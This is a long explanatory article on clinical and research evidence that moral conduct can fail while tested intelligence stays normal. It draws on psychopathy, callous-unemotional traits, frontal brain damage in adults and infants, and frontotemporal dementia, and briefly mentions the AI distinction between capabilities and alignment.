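# Moral conduct and intelligence in psychopathy and frontal brain damage

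## What does it mean for moral conduct and intelligence to come apart?

Moral conduct is how a person actually treats others. Intelligence, as psychologists measure it, is performance on standard tests of reasoning, knowledge and memory. Clinicians have long described people who perform normally on such tests but lie to, exploit or injure others, or stop caring about them. Some have psychopathy, a lasting pattern of personality, and others have an injury or disease of the frontal lobes. These cases also interest people who think about artificial intelligence, who distinguish a system's capabilities (what it can do) from its alignment (whether it pursues what people want it to pursue). If ability and good values are separate parts of a mind, a mind could gain one without gaining the other.

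*Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* (Boes, Grafft and colleagues, 2011) describes B.W., a 14-year-old American boy born with a malformation in the lower middle part of his left frontal lobe. At eleven he scored 94 for verbal and 116 for non-verbal intelligence, where the average is 100. At thirteen he completed a task that compares moral wrongs with breaches of convention, and like his siblings he rated the moral wrongs as worse. He gave pain as the reason for not punching someone in the face, and said of a story about hair-pulling that "boys should never hurt a girl". By then he had set fires at home and in his family's church, threatened his mother with a knife and talked friends into stealing from their parents for him. The day after his father restrained him to protect a sibling, he crept up behind his father and hit him on the head with a wrench.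 His father said he did it "in cold blood, without any emotion". His parents had no such trouble with the five other children they were raising.

The contrast between moral conduct and intelligence is a little less clear than it looks. B.W. planned poorly on a puzzle and learned nothing from his losses in a gambling game. On a standard set of moral dilemmas, he reasoned mainly about how to keep himself out of trouble, and he objected to breaking a playground swing because he might get detention. So "normal intelligence" here means normal results on most of the abilities psychologists test, and "knows the rules" may suggest more moral understanding than he had.

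### Four conditions

Callous-unemotional (CU) traits, meaning a lack of guilt, empathy and concern in a child or adolescent, appear earliest. According to *Measurement invariance of the inventory of Callous‑Unemotional traits in different age groups*, they can occur as early as preschool age, which leaves little or no earlier period of ordinary conduct to compare with. Psychiatrists use them to identify a more severe and stable form of conduct disorder, though *Do Children with High Callous-Unemotional Traits Have Attentional Deficits to Emotional Stimuli?* notes that some children have the traits without serious conduct problems.

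Psychopathy is a personality pattern of shallow feeling, callousness, manipulation and impulsive antisocial behaviour. Researchers study it mostly in adults, but it begins in childhood, typically with no earlier period of normal behaviour. *Cortical Structure in Relation to Empathy and Psychopathy in 800 Incarcerated Men* (Radecki, Maurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 1.2% of adults have high levels of psychopathy, compared with up to 25% of prisoners.

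Acquired sociopathy is a lasting breakdown of social conduct after brain damage in someone who previously behaved normally. It can begin at any age, after a tumour, stroke or accident. The damage is most often to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), which is malformed in B.W. The term entered the neurological literature through a report on patient EVR, a company comptroller whose finances and marriage collapsed after brain surgery. De Oliveira-Souza, Paranhos and colleagues (2019), in *Gender and Hemispheric Asymmetries in Acquired Sociopathy*, searched publications up to April 2018 and found only 85 usable cases. They included B.W., though they acknowledged that a defect present from birth is not strictly "acquired".

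Behavioural-variant frontotemporal dementia (bvFTD) is a degenerative disease of the frontal and temporal lobes that first changes personality and conduct, usually after decades of ordinary life. *Fourteen years later* (Piguet, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 110 patients in Sydney, whose symptoms began at 58 on average, with a range from 32 to nearly 75. At the first visit, 83% had lost sympathy or empathy, and 89% were apathetic. The damage keeps spreading, unlike damage from a single injury. *Mapping the clinical correlates of brain hypoperfusion in behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia* describes changes in conduct that often precede significant cognitive decline, so the gap between conduct and intellect may be wide only for a time.

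### Knowing, judging, being moved and acting

Calling someone immoral conflates at least four things. Moral knowledge is the ability to state which acts are forbidden and why. Moral judgement is a person's verdict on a particular act. Moral motivation is the urge to act on that verdict, and moral conduct is what the person then does to others.

Lack of knowledge alone can lead a considerate person to do wrong. A visitor might photograph a funeral because nobody has explained that this is a grave offence in that country, and would be mortified to find out.

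A change confined to judgement is harder to find, but an experiment comes close. Sébastien Tassy's group uses dilemmas such as this one: deadly fumes are rising toward 53 hospital patients, and the only way to save them is to divert the fumes into a room where one patient is asleep. Participants answer two questions, whether diverting the fumes is acceptable and whether they would do it. As Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, recount, disrupting the outer part of the right frontal lobe with magnetic stimulation altered answers to the first question and left answers to the second alone. (Whether an altered verdict on such a case counts as a failure is open to argument.)

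The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) describes a hypothetical woman who has worked for twenty years to help the sick and poor. She decides that she has done enough and no longer feels moved to help, yet she still judges that she morally ought to, and she is neither depressed nor apathetic. Philosophers disagree about whether someone can sincerely make such a judgement and feel no motivation at all. Internalists hold that a sincere moral judgement necessarily motivates to some degree, at least in a rational person, so someone wholly unmoved is either insincere or has not grasped the concept. Externalists hold that the link between judgement and motivation may be reliable but is a contingent fact about human psychology. Adina Roskies argued in 2003 that people with vmPFC damage are counterexamples to internalism, and critics replied that these patients may lack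 moral concepts or may be motivated after all. Treating judgement and motivation as separable is therefore already a small philosophical commitment, but without it we could not ask whether a patient has one and lacks the other.

Only conduct fails when a person knows what is right, judges that they should do it and wants to do it, but does something else. Weakness of will is the everyday example. A possible clinical example is in *Assessing criminal responsibility and recidivism risk*, which describes people with bvFTD who may understand what they are doing, and occasionally admit that it was wrong, but cannot regulate their behaviour. However, admitting that an act was wrong doesn't prove that the person felt any pull to stop, so they may have lost the motivation to do the right thing too.

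The wording of a question can determine which of the four a study measures. When Tassy and colleagues gave their dilemmas to 102 French students, those with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say that they would sacrifice the one person, but no more likely to call it acceptable. The result for the overall trait score was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), 91 of the students were women, and saying "I would" on a questionnaire is very different from acting. Wording can also blur the distinction between knowledge and judgement. *Beyond Trolleyology* reports a study in which American online workers said either what they themselves found acceptable or what society would accept. Differences in both kinds of answer seemed to contribute to the link between psychopathy and unusual answers.

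### What the tests measure

An IQ test is a series of short problems with right answers, such as defining a word or completing a pattern. Test makers scale the results so that the population averages 100 with a standard deviation of 15, so about 16% of people score below 85, 84% below 115 and 98% below 130. B.W.'s two scores put him at roughly the 34th and 86th percentiles for his age.

Neuropsychologists test executive function (planning, inhibition and switching between rules) separately. In the Wisconsin card sorting test, a person sorts cards by colour, shape or number and has to find the new rule by trial and error each time it changes. In the trail making test, the person joins numbers and letters in alternation, from 1 to A to 2 to B. In the verbal fluency test, the person has one minute to produce as many words as possible beginning with a given letter.

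Unlike daily life, all of these tests have an examiner who sets the goal, says when to begin and marks the answer. In 1991 Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess sent three people with frontal damage to do a list of errands in a shopping street, subject to a few rules. The three patients did very badly, though most of their scores on conventional executive tests were good. The Hotel task is a similar test done indoors. The person has fifteen minutes to try five jobs, including compiling bills and sorting coins. That is too little time to finish any of them, and the score depends on how evenly the person divides the time between them.

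In *Intelligence and executive functions in frontotemporal dementia*, Roca, Manes and colleagues (2013) compared 35 people with bvFTD with 14 healthy people. The patients' deficits in card sorting, fluency and trail making disappeared after the researchers adjusted for general intelligence, which suggests that these tests largely measure general intelligence. Differences between the groups remained on the Hotel task, on a gambling task that requires learning from losses, and on a test of noticing when a character in a story has unwittingly said something hurtful. Scores on the Hotel task had almost no correlation with general intelligence (0.08, compared with 0.61 for trail making).

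The lifelike tests may not measure whatever has gone wrong with these people's conduct. Smith, Pinasco and colleagues (2022), in *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions*, gave three such tests to 32 people with damage in various parts of the cortex. Loss of reasoning ability did not explain the deficits, but the deficits did not correlate strongly with one another either. Smith and colleagues suggest that complex tasks have many components, and that a problem with any of them can impair performance. A person may do badly on the Hotel task and still be kind. Neither type of test measures whether the person cares about anyone, and Boes and colleagues suspect that this is why patients like B.W. score close to normal, since profound self-centredness need not impair performance on a card-sorting test.

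Psychopathy is measured with its own instrument, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R). Trained raters interview the person and, because lying is one of the symptoms, also read the institutional file. They score 20 items as 0, 1 or 2, for a total between 0 and 40, and researchers commonly treat 30 or more as high. Eight items form Factor 1, the interpersonal and emotional traits, which *Rational, emotional, or both?* lists as superficial charm, grandiosity, pathological lying, manipulation, lack of remorse, shallow affect, lack of empathy and failure to accept responsibility. Ten more form Factor 2, which covers lifestyle and antisocial behaviour, including impulsivity, proneness to boredom, juvenile delinquency and criminal versatility. The last two items count only toward the total.

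Reaching 30 on the checklist requires points from both factors. Factor 2 and the two items that belong to neither factor yield at most 24 points, so recklessness and crime alone are not enough. Factor 1 and the same two items yield at most 20, so a thoroughly callous person with a steady life and a clean record cannot reach 30 either. Because the checklist counts bad conduct, the finding that high scorers behave badly partly reflects how they were scored. Intelligence is not on the checklist, and among the 804 prisoners in the study by Radecki and colleagues, high scorers had a mean IQ of 100.0 and low scorers 98.6, a difference well within chance. In self-reported empathy, Factor 1 was associated with less concern for people in trouble, and Factor 2 with less of a habit of taking another person's point of view.

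### Two regions of the brain

The vmPFC lies at the bottom of the frontal lobes, above the eye sockets, and extends up the lobes' inner surfaces, where the two hemispheres meet. Its best-supported role is helping to assign value to options. *Economic and social values in the brain* divides social value into the value a person places on other people, on outcomes that benefit others, and on outcomes that conform to social norms. The paper describes the precise mechanisms behind patients' social deficits as still unclear.

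The amygdala is a cluster of small nuclei deep in each temporal lobe, behind the temples. Berretta, Manni and Soligo (2026), in *Traumatic brain injury, neurobiology of aggression and antisocial behavior*, describe it as part of a network that quickly picks out what matters for survival and gives it emotional weight. They assign the vmPFC to a second network, which adds social and autobiographical context, including whether an action would be appropriate. Signals from the medial prefrontal cortex help regulate the amygdala's response, so damage to either region can disrupt this regulation.

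Neither region is solely responsible for moral conduct. De Oliveira-Souza and colleagues cite antisocial changes after damage to the thalamus, the brainstem and other areas outside the vmPFC. They also cite people with extensive damage to both frontal lobes who showed no such change. Even B.W.'s case does not isolate one region, because when surgeons operated to stop his epilepsy, pathologists found abnormal cells in his left amygdala that the scans had missed.

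### Single and double dissociation

Neuropsychologists call it a dissociation when one ability or trait is impaired while another stays normal in the same person or group. B.W., with ordinary IQ scores but violent, manipulative conduct, is an example. In a double dissociation, one condition impairs A but not B, and another impairs B but not A. Tassy and colleagues' two results roughly fit this pattern, since magnetic stimulation altered judgement but not choice, while psychopathic traits were associated with altered choice but ordinary judgement. To show a double dissociation between intelligence and moral conduct, we would still need people whose intelligence test scores have dropped severely but who continue to treat others decently.

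## What happens to an adult's conduct after damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex?

Unlike B.W., adults with vmPFC damage usually had a normal period beforehand. They had held jobs, kept friends and often married before a tumour, a burst blood vessel or an accident, so relatives and employers can say what changed. Some patients ruin their finances and marriages afterwards, a few commit serious crimes, and others behave much as they did before.

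### Patient EVR

EVR was a successful accountant, long married and the comptroller of a home-building firm, when his personality began to change at about 35. Doctors found a large meningioma, a tumour of the membranes around the brain, pressing on both frontal lobes from below. Surgeons removed it, but he was left with damage to the undersides and lower inner surfaces of both lobes. Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio published the case in 1985, and *Case studies of focal prefrontal lesions in Man* (Loring and Meador, 2006) retells it.

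EVR returned to work after three months. He soon resigned to invest in a building partnership with a former colleague who had been sacked, and lost all his savings. Several later employers dismissed him, mostly because he was late and disorganised. His wife left him, he moved in with his parents, and a second marriage also ended in divorce. He then considered marrying a woman 14 years older than himself, hoping to persuade her to back a business driving wealthy people around the country in a motor home. Shaving and washing his hair could take him a whole day. He agonised over the brand and price of small purchases, and he refused to throw away dead houseplants, five broken televisions and bags of empty orange juice cans.

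None of this showed in his test results. Two years after the operation, he scored 120 for verbal and 108 for non-verbal intelligence, at roughly the 91st and 70th percentiles, and 140 on a memory scale where 100 is average. In the card sorting test, he found all six rules in 70 cards, when a perfect performance takes 60. A standard personality questionnaire showed nothing abnormal. He kept up with world events, could discuss the economy, and gave sensible answers to social problems that examiners described to him.

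In one evaluation, EVR passed tests of reasoning, memory and planning, which seemed to leave only his attitude to explain his difficulties. The evaluators therefore concluded that he had no neurological dysfunction and that his difficulties were emotional and could be treated with psychotherapy.

Acquired sociopathy got its name from EVR's case, but he did not behave very badly. Loring and Meador describe his manners and temper as appropriate, and mention no theft, threat or assault. They keep the term for people who behaved far worse. The case is also less clear-cut than its fame suggests, because EVR's personality changed before the operation, while the tumour was compressing more of the brain than the surgery eventually damaged. Nobody had tested his intelligence when he was well, so the belief that he lost none of it rests on his high later scores and his former job.

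### Phineas Gage and K.M.

In 1848 an explosion drove a long iron rod through the left side of the skull of Phineas Gage, a railway construction foreman. A local newspaper reported that he was "in full possession of his reason" the following afternoon. His doctor, John Harlow, wrote that year that Gage's memory was as perfect as ever, but he was childish, judged sizes and sums of money badly, and would not have sold a few pebbles for $1,000. Henry Bigelow of Harvard then examined Gage and pronounced him "quite recovered in faculties of body and mind". Loring and Meador note that 11 of the 14 references to Gage in American medical journals before 1868 relied on Bigelow, and that none described any change in behaviour. For twenty years doctors cited Gage as proof that a person could lose much of the frontal lobes without harm.

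Harlow did not publish the now familiar account of Gage until 1868. Gage's employers had thought him their most capable foreman, but after the injury they refused to give him his job back. He had become fitful, profane and obstinate, and he kept making plans and dropping them. This is good evidence that he changed in ways the people around him found hard to live with, but poor evidence of sociopathy, since Harlow complained of swearing and a lack of deference, not of crime or violence. The claim that Gage's intellect survived is also weak, because intelligence tests did not exist yet and Harlow remarked that Gage misjudged sizes and money.

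K.M., a less famous patient, behaved better after losing more of his frontal lobes. A skull fracture at 16 had damaged both lobes and left him with severe epilepsy. He became violent, stubborn and destructive, and seemed to enjoy frightening the neighbours. When he was 27, the surgeon Wilder Penfield removed about a third of the mass of both frontal lobes to stop the seizures. Two months later K.M.'s IQ had risen from 83 to 94, though practice and a different version of the test may explain some of the gain. He also became considerate and good-humoured. Six years after the operation he was one of the more popular people in his village, and his relatives called him his "old self". Penfield and the psychologist Donald Hebb concluded that the activity of abnormal brain tissue can do more harm than the complete absence of that tissue. The amount of frontal lobe a person has lost is therefore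 a bad guide to how they will behave.

### Working for someone else

Cases like these get into the literature because they are striking, and most studies of groups with vmPFC damage have had fewer than ten patients. *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation* (Lockwood, Cutler and colleagues, 2024) compared 25 such patients with 15 people whose damage lay elsewhere in the brain and 40 healthy people. Most of the patients had had a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed over the surface of the brain, at least two years earlier. The three groups did not differ in age, gender, apathy or cognitive ability, which was measured by speed on the trail making test. They were not matched on IQ. Both groups of patients had less education than the healthy people, but adjusting for this did not change the main results.

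Each participant first squeezed a handle as hard as possible so that the researchers could set later demands as a percentage of that person's strength. On each trial, the participant could rest for one credit or earn two to ten credits by squeezing at 30% to 70% of their maximum for at least one second out of three. The researchers converted the credits into money, up to £5. Participants earned credits for themselves on 75 trials and for a stranger on another 75. The stranger was an actor, and participants had seen only a gloved hand waving round a door. The stranger would supposedly never know what the task had been, so participants had no reputation to protect and could expect no favour in return.

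The patients with vmPFC damage were as willing to work for themselves as healthy people and patients with damage elsewhere, but they were less willing to work for the stranger. Their odds of accepting an offer to do so were a third of the healthy group's (odds ratio 0.33) and just under a quarter of those of the patients with damage elsewhere (0.23). If a healthy person would accept a certain offer 80% of the time, a comparable patient with vmPFC damage would accept it about 57% of the time. Overall, the vmPFC group earned about a quarter less for the stranger than either of the other groups.

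They also tried less hard once they had agreed to help. They squeezed hard enough 95% of the time when the reward was their own, but only 87% of the time when it was for the stranger. Healthy people did so 98% and 97% of the time, respectively. Lockwood and colleagues call this "superficial prosociality", though the force applied by the vmPFC group differed significantly only from that of the healthy group, not from that of the other patients.

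To find out what lay behind the choices, the researchers fitted a model in which effort eats into the value of a reward:

value of working = reward − K × effort²

Because effort is squared, doubling it quadruples the reward needed to make up for it. K sets how much reward a person needs for a given effort, and the model that fitted best gave each person one K for their own rewards and another for the stranger's. Participants tended to have a higher K for the stranger, including the healthy ones, so some selfishness is normal. The K for the stranger was 2.18 times as high in the vmPFC group as in the patients with other damage, while the K for their own rewards was almost identical (a ratio of 1.02).

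This is the closest the literature comes to isolating moral motivation, at least the everyday helpful kind. The screen showed the effort, the reward and the recipient every time, so patients could not have failed through ignorance. They did the same task with the same hand when the money was theirs, so weakness does not explain the failure either. General apathy would have reduced their work for themselves as well as for others.

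The two comparisons behind those odds ratios are only modestly significant, however (p = 0.034 and 0.029), the study was not preregistered, and the experimenters knew who had which kind of damage. The evidence that work for oneself was unchanged is also modest, since the data were about three times as likely if the groups did not differ as if they did. Declining to squeeze a handle to earn a stranger a few more pence is also very different from cheating or hurting someone.

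The vmPFC patients' choices also depended less on effort, whoever was going to benefit, which does not fit a purely moral reading. As the work got harder, healthy people's acceptance fell from 92% of the easiest offers to 64% of the hardest, while the vmPFC group's fell only from 81% to 63%. The patients were turning down easy work that healthy people would have taken. Patients with damage elsewhere fell in between and did not differ significantly from either group, so the weaker effect of effort may be partly a result of brain damage in general.

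The effect depended on where in the vmPFC the damage lay. Lockwood and colleagues compared patients point by point across the brain, adding five people with damage higher up the inner frontal surface. Damage to the medial part of the vmPFC, near the midline, was associated with less willingness to work for the stranger and more willingness to work for oneself. Within the vmPFC group, patients with damage further out to the side were more willing to work for the stranger and less willing to work for themselves. This comparison is with other vmPFC patients, not with healthy people. Lockwood and colleagues do not claim a sharp border between the two areas, and 25 people is a small sample for this kind of mapping. If the pattern holds up, it would help to explain why some earlier studies found vmPFC patients less generous and at least one found them more cooperative, since a group's average would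 depend on where its members' damage lay.

### How antisocial do these patients become?

Steven Anderson's group had studied more than 25 people injured as adults, and reported in 1999 that these patients generally did not steal or attack anyone and harmed mainly themselves. EVR fits that description well. The group was contrasting them with two patients injured in infancy, whose conduct was much worse.

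The published cases of acquired sociopathy look worse, as one would expect if severe cases are more likely to be published. De Oliveira-Souza and colleagues list what each of the 85 patients in their review did. A 30-year-old bookkeeper became impulsive and unpredictable after surgery and lost her job because she didn't turn up reliably. A 33-year-old man who had been honest and dependable went bankrupt and got divorced. Another man, who had previously had an excellent character, was arrested twice for robbery and seemed indifferent to the disgrace of prison. A 48-year-old man made sexual proposals to his seven-year-old daughter and her friends. The review's definition of sociopathy requires a lasting disregard for other people's rights, which broadly matches Factor 2 of the psychopathy checklist. Patients could meet it without the charm, grandiosity or coldness of Factor 1.

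To learn how common such changes are, we need to study people chosen for their injuries, not their behaviour. The Vietnam Head Injury Study comes closest. It followed American soldiers who had survived penetrating brain wounds between 1967 and 1970, and 520 of them came to a military hospital in Washington for a week of examinations in the early 1980s. Grafman, Schwab and colleagues (1996), in *Frontal lobe injuries, violence, and aggression*, used questionnaires about 279 of these men and 57 uninjured veterans. A relative or friend, usually the man's wife, filled them in. Fifteen items dealt with aggression, from being easily annoyed to getting into fights, and a man scored a point for each one he did at least "sometimes".

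Men with damage confined to the medial (20 men) or orbital (14 men) parts of the frontal lobes scored higher than both the uninjured veterans and men with damage elsewhere. Most of the difference was in verbal aggression. Up to 60% of the relatives of men with purely frontal damage endorsed the mildest items, such as getting annoyed easily. At least 20% endorsed more open aggression, such as cursing at people, and no more than 14% endorsed any item about physical violence. When Grafman and colleagues counted only what the men did "almost always", the two frontal groups still scored higher than the uninjured veterans but no longer differed from men with other brain injuries.

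The army had tested these men's intelligence before they went to Vietnam, which provides a baseline that is usually missing. Those with purely medial frontal damage averaged the 60th percentile before the injury and the 67th more than a decade after it. The orbital group rose from the 58th to the 65th, and the uninjured veterans from the 59th to the 69th. On average, the men with frontal damage had gained almost as much as the uninjured men, but their families still found them harder to live with. The groups are small, but these figures are better evidence than any single history that conduct can deteriorate while intelligence does not, which EVR's case could only suggest.

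Asking relatives also had problems. Wives of injured men may have blamed the wound for ordinary bad temper, and a questionnaire about anger cannot measure callousness. The men's own reports would not have been more reliable. Of those who told the neurologist that they had never been violent, 18% had a relative or friend who said they had been, and men with orbital damage seemed particularly unaware of how they behaved.

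### People who turn to crime

Another kind of study starts with people who broke the law after a brain injury. Darby, Horn and colleagues (2018), in *Lesion network localization of criminal behavior*, searched the medical literature and found 17 cases in which the timing suggested that brain damage had led to the crimes. Fifteen of these people had no criminal history before the damage, and the other two stopped offending once doctors treated it. Twelve had committed violent crimes such as assault, rape and murder. Seven were under 18 when the damage occurred, so the series is not limited to adults.

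The 17 injuries were scattered. Nine were in the medial or orbital frontal lobe and six were in the temporal lobes. At least seven did not touch the vmPFC or the neighbouring orbital cortex. Darby and colleagues suspected that the damaged places belonged to one network, and tested this with lesion network mapping. They traced each injury from its published scan onto a standard brain. Then they used recordings of resting brain activity from 1,000 healthy people to map the regions where activity rose and fell in step with activity at the injured spot. Finally, they overlaid the 17 maps.

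All 17 injuries were connected in this sense to the orbitofrontal cortex and the front of the temporal lobes, and 16 were connected to the vmPFC. A comparison set of 63 injuries that had caused other neurological problems did not show the same pattern. Darby and colleagues' network matched regions that other studies had linked to assigning value and to working out what other people think, but not those linked to empathy or cognitive control. The network was nearly the same in a second set of 23 offenders, for whom it was unclear whether the injury came before the crimes.

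This study mapped the connections in healthy people and did not scan or test the offenders, so we do not know whether the distant regions of their brains were working badly, or whether their moral decisions were abnormal. *The origins of evil* (Dugré and Potvin, 2022) also analysed 17 people who became antisocial after brain damage, but used brain activity during tasks instead of at rest. It found much less agreement between cases, with an overlap of at most 29.4%.

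Later work has added detail but few new patients. In 2025 Isaiah Kletenik and colleagues compared the injuries in 17 cases of new criminal behaviour with 706 injuries that had caused other symptoms, such as memory loss or depression. According to the abstract reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Brain Injury Could Explain Sudden Criminal Behavior*, the offenders' injuries were far more likely to cross the right uncinate fasciculus, a bundle of fibres that links the orbitofrontal cortex with the amygdala and the temporal lobe. Christopher Filley, who worked on the study, argues in *Certain Brain Injuries May Be Linked to Violent Crime* (2026) that the order of events suggests the damage played a causal role. He adds that many people with this damage never commit a violent crime and that most criminals don't have it.

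Miller, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression finds two distinct network injury patterns*, widened the search to any new aggression and collected 61 cases. In one group of 47, the injured spot was connected mainly to the vmPFC and nearby regions. In the other 14, it was connected mainly to the anterior cingulate cortex, an area higher up the inner surface of the frontal lobes that is involved in motivation. Of the 30 people who had committed crimes, 25 were in the vmPFC group. This adds only limited support for the earlier result, because 29 of the 61 patients had also been in Darby's sample and the vmPFC group was larger to begin with. Crime was recorded for 53% of the vmPFC group and 36% of the other, a gap that could easily be chance with only 14 people in the smaller group.

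All these collections share a bias. When Darby's study appeared, an expert pointed out in a comment published by the Science Media Centre that doctors tend to write up a case when they find a link between an injury and a crime, and the many cases without one never reach a journal. Even the published links can be doubtful. The review by de Oliveira-Souza and colleagues includes Charles Whitman, who killed 16 people in 1966 and turned out to have a brain tumour, among its 85 cases of acquired sociopathy. But *Forensic neuropathology* (2026) notes that most of the experts involved said nobody could establish a connection between the tumour and the killings.

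A study that begins with offenders also cannot show how often such injuries lead to crime. Darby and colleagues quote rates of violence or crime of about 9% after traumatic brain injury and 14% after frontal lobe injury. The second figure comes from the Vietnam study, where it was the highest share of relatives who endorsed an item such as "gets into fights with people", so it is not a crime rate and is probably higher than the true one. Among 144 British veterans of the Second World War with penetrating head wounds, five had committed crimes or misdemeanours, and all five had purely frontal damage. Serious crime after an adult frontal injury therefore seems to be real but uncommon, and a short temper, unreliability and bad decisions are much more typical. Even in Miller's collection, which includes only people who became aggressive, most of those whose reports gave enough detail had lashed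 out on impulse, without planning to hurt anyone.

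## What happens when the same damage comes in infancy?

EVR and the Vietnam veterans had learned how to treat other people long before their injuries. Injuries in infancy come before that learning, so they can show whether people need the frontal lobes to learn moral rules as well as to follow them. Frontal damage seems to have worse effects in infancy than in adulthood. Research on language had given some reason to expect the opposite. Price, Daffner and colleagues (1990), in *The Comportmental Learning Disabilities of Early Frontal Lobe Damage*, point out that most children with severe damage to the left hemisphere before the age of five develop roughly normal language, while the same damage in an adult causes lasting difficulties.

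### Two patients from Iowa

In 1999 Steven Anderson's group at the University of Iowa described a woman of 20 and a man of 23 who had suffered frontal brain damage before the age of 16 months. A vehicle had run over the woman when she was 15 months old, and she seemed to recover within days. But from the age of three she hardly responded to punishment. By 14 she was so disruptive that she had to move into the first of several treatment centres. She stole from her family and other children, shoplifted, lied constantly and attacked people. She became pregnant at 18 and was dangerously insensitive to the baby's needs.

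Surgeons removed a tumour from the man's right frontal lobe when he was three months old. As a boy he was unmotivated and occasionally exploded in anger, but he finished high school. He then spent his days watching television in filthy rooms, ran up large debts and committed petty, badly planned thefts. He threatened people, sometimes assaulted them, and often lied for no apparent reason. He fathered a child but did not meet his obligations as a parent.

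Neither patient showed guilt or remorse. Both came from stable middle-class homes with college-educated parents who had devoted much time and money to them, and their siblings were well adjusted. Programmes meant to correct their behaviour failed, including, for the woman, psychiatric drugs and a system of rewards and penalties in residential care.

Their test results, as percentiles, were as follows (50 is average, and a low figure always means a poor performance):

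| Test | Woman | Man |
|---|---|---|
| General information | 37 | 63 |
| Repeating digits | 25 | 37 |
| Mental arithmetic | 37 | 63 |
| Finding similarities between words | 37 | 25 |
| Copying patterns with blocks | 75 | 75 |
| Matching digits to symbols | 25 | 25 |
| Recalling a word list after 30 minutes | 99 | 68 |
| Verbal fluency | 43 | 15 |
| Card sorting: repeating an outdated rule | 1 | 88 |
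| Tower of Hanoi, five attempts | 7, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 7, 51, 1, 1, 1 |

The first six rows come from the Wechsler intelligence scale, and all the scores in them are between the 25th and 75th percentiles. The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Both patients did very badly on it, and the woman also kept sorting cards by rules that no longer applied. Because they had poor executive function despite ordinary intelligence, they are less clear examples of a dissociation than EVR, who sorted cards almost perfectly.

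The two patients also failed to learn from losses in a gambling game. Players draw from four decks of cards. Two decks pay $100 a card, but their penalties are so large that players lose an average of $250 over every ten cards. The other two pay only $50 a card, but players gain an average of $250 over every ten. Healthy people gradually come to prefer the second pair, and their palms begin to sweat slightly before they draw from a losing deck. Neither patient developed the preference or the sweating, though both sweated normally at a sudden loud noise. People who suffer prefrontal damage as adults fail in the same way.

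The early patients differed from the adults in their moral reasoning. Anderson's group used the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's interview, in which people are asked, for instance, whether a man called Heinz should steal a drug to save his dying wife. Either answer is acceptable, and the score depends on the reasons. In the first of Kohlberg's six stages, people want to avoid punishment; in the second, to get a good deal; in the third, to live up to what those close to them expect; and in the fourth, to uphold the law and their duties to society. Reasoning at the fifth stage is based on a social contract, and at the sixth on universal principles. Both patients treated the dilemmas mainly as a matter of avoiding punishment, which is typical of ten-year-olds. They also thought of few solutions to ordinary disputes, such as two people wanting to watch different television channels. By contrast,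 a man whose vmPFC damage dated from the age of 35 reasoned at around the fourth or fifth stage, according to a table of earlier studies in *Unravelling moral cognition in acquired brain injury* (Lloyd, Montoya and colleagues, 2021).

### J.P., G.K., M.H. and B.W.

The oldest well-documented case is J.P., born in 1912, whom Spafford Ackerly and Arthur Benton presented at a medical meeting in 1947. Anderson, Wisnowski and colleagues retell his story in *Consistency of neuropsychological outcome following damage to prefrontal cortex* (2009). At two or three, J.P. would wander more than a mile from home without fear of getting lost, and whippings did not stop him. He was elaborately polite to adults but boastful and bossy with other children, who strongly disliked him. His school expelled him. Later he stole cars for joyrides and never kept a job for more than a few months. His IQ was 92. A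 surgeon who opened his skull in 1933 found a shrunken left frontal lobe and no frontal cortex on the right. Ackerly and Benton thought J.P. had probably been born with these abnormalities, though he had fallen off a bed at four and had convulsions for hours afterwards.

Price and colleagues described two more patients. G.K. had bleeding around the brain in his first week of life. His IQ was 96, but over ten years he entered psychiatric hospitals 27 times and prison eight times. Once, after a ward attendant had restricted him for bad behaviour, he slipped out of the locked unit, scratched the attendant's car with broken glass, signed his own name, went back in and denied everything. M.H. was hit by a car at age four. She threatened her family with a knife, and social workers took her baby into care when it was 20 days old. Her IQ was 78, so her case is weak evidence that conduct can fail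 while intelligence stays normal.

On the Heinz dilemma, M.H. said Heinz should not steal the drug because he would go to jail and "fry in the electric chair". G.K. gave a third-stage answer, saying Heinz should steal it because human life is more important than money. But when G.K. made a vulnerable woman pregnant, his main concern was that her father looked like a famous American football player and might kill him.

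G.K. and M.H. also had trouble with problems that had nothing to do with morality. They were shown two healthy plants and two sick ones, along with the food, water and leaf lotion each had received, but neither could work out that the food made the difference. Among American children of about 12, 85% show at least some sign of the reasoning this problem requires. In another test, they had to find four flaws in directions given over the telephone to a lost driver. G.K. found two, and M.H. thought the directions were fine. Someone who cannot work out what a lost driver needs to know may well miss other people's needs too, even without being callous.

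B.W., the boy with the malformed vmPFC, had the same difficulty with punishment. His parents described a "cause and effect problem" in which they would punish him for something and he would do it again the next day. Boes and colleagues compare him with two adults who had damage of similar size in nearly the same place, also on the left. The adults had mild behavioural problems or none. The comparison is useful because the damage differs mainly in timing, but B.W. also had epilepsy and abnormal cells in his amygdala, which the adults presumably did not.

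### How typical are these patients?

Like the published adult cases, this sample is biased, because most of these people came to researchers' attention through their bad behaviour. Social services referred M.H. after she neglected her baby, and B.W. came to an emergency room talking about suicide.

Anderson and colleagues reduced this bias by selecting people based on their injuries. They included every patient in the Iowa registry whose prefrontal cortex was damaged before about age five and who had little or no damage elsewhere, no family history of serious mental illness and a parent available to interview. The seven patients were aged 4 to 32. Six had severe social problems, and none of the three adults could live independently. Five of those six had generally normal intelligence, though one of the five had an overall IQ of 84. The sixth had an IQ of 71. Of seven comparison patients with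 childhood damage outside the frontal lobes, none had severe social problems, and the two adults had degrees, jobs and spouses.

The seventh frontal patient was a nine-year-old girl who got on well at school and elsewhere, apart from occasional aggression towards her siblings. Her IQ was 93, lower than that of four of the six patients with severe problems, so intelligence does not explain why she did better. Anderson and colleagues suggest that being female may have protected her, because her damage was only on the right and some evidence from adults suggests that the left side matters more in women. One case is not enough to establish this, and she may also develop problems later, as the man from the 1999 report did.

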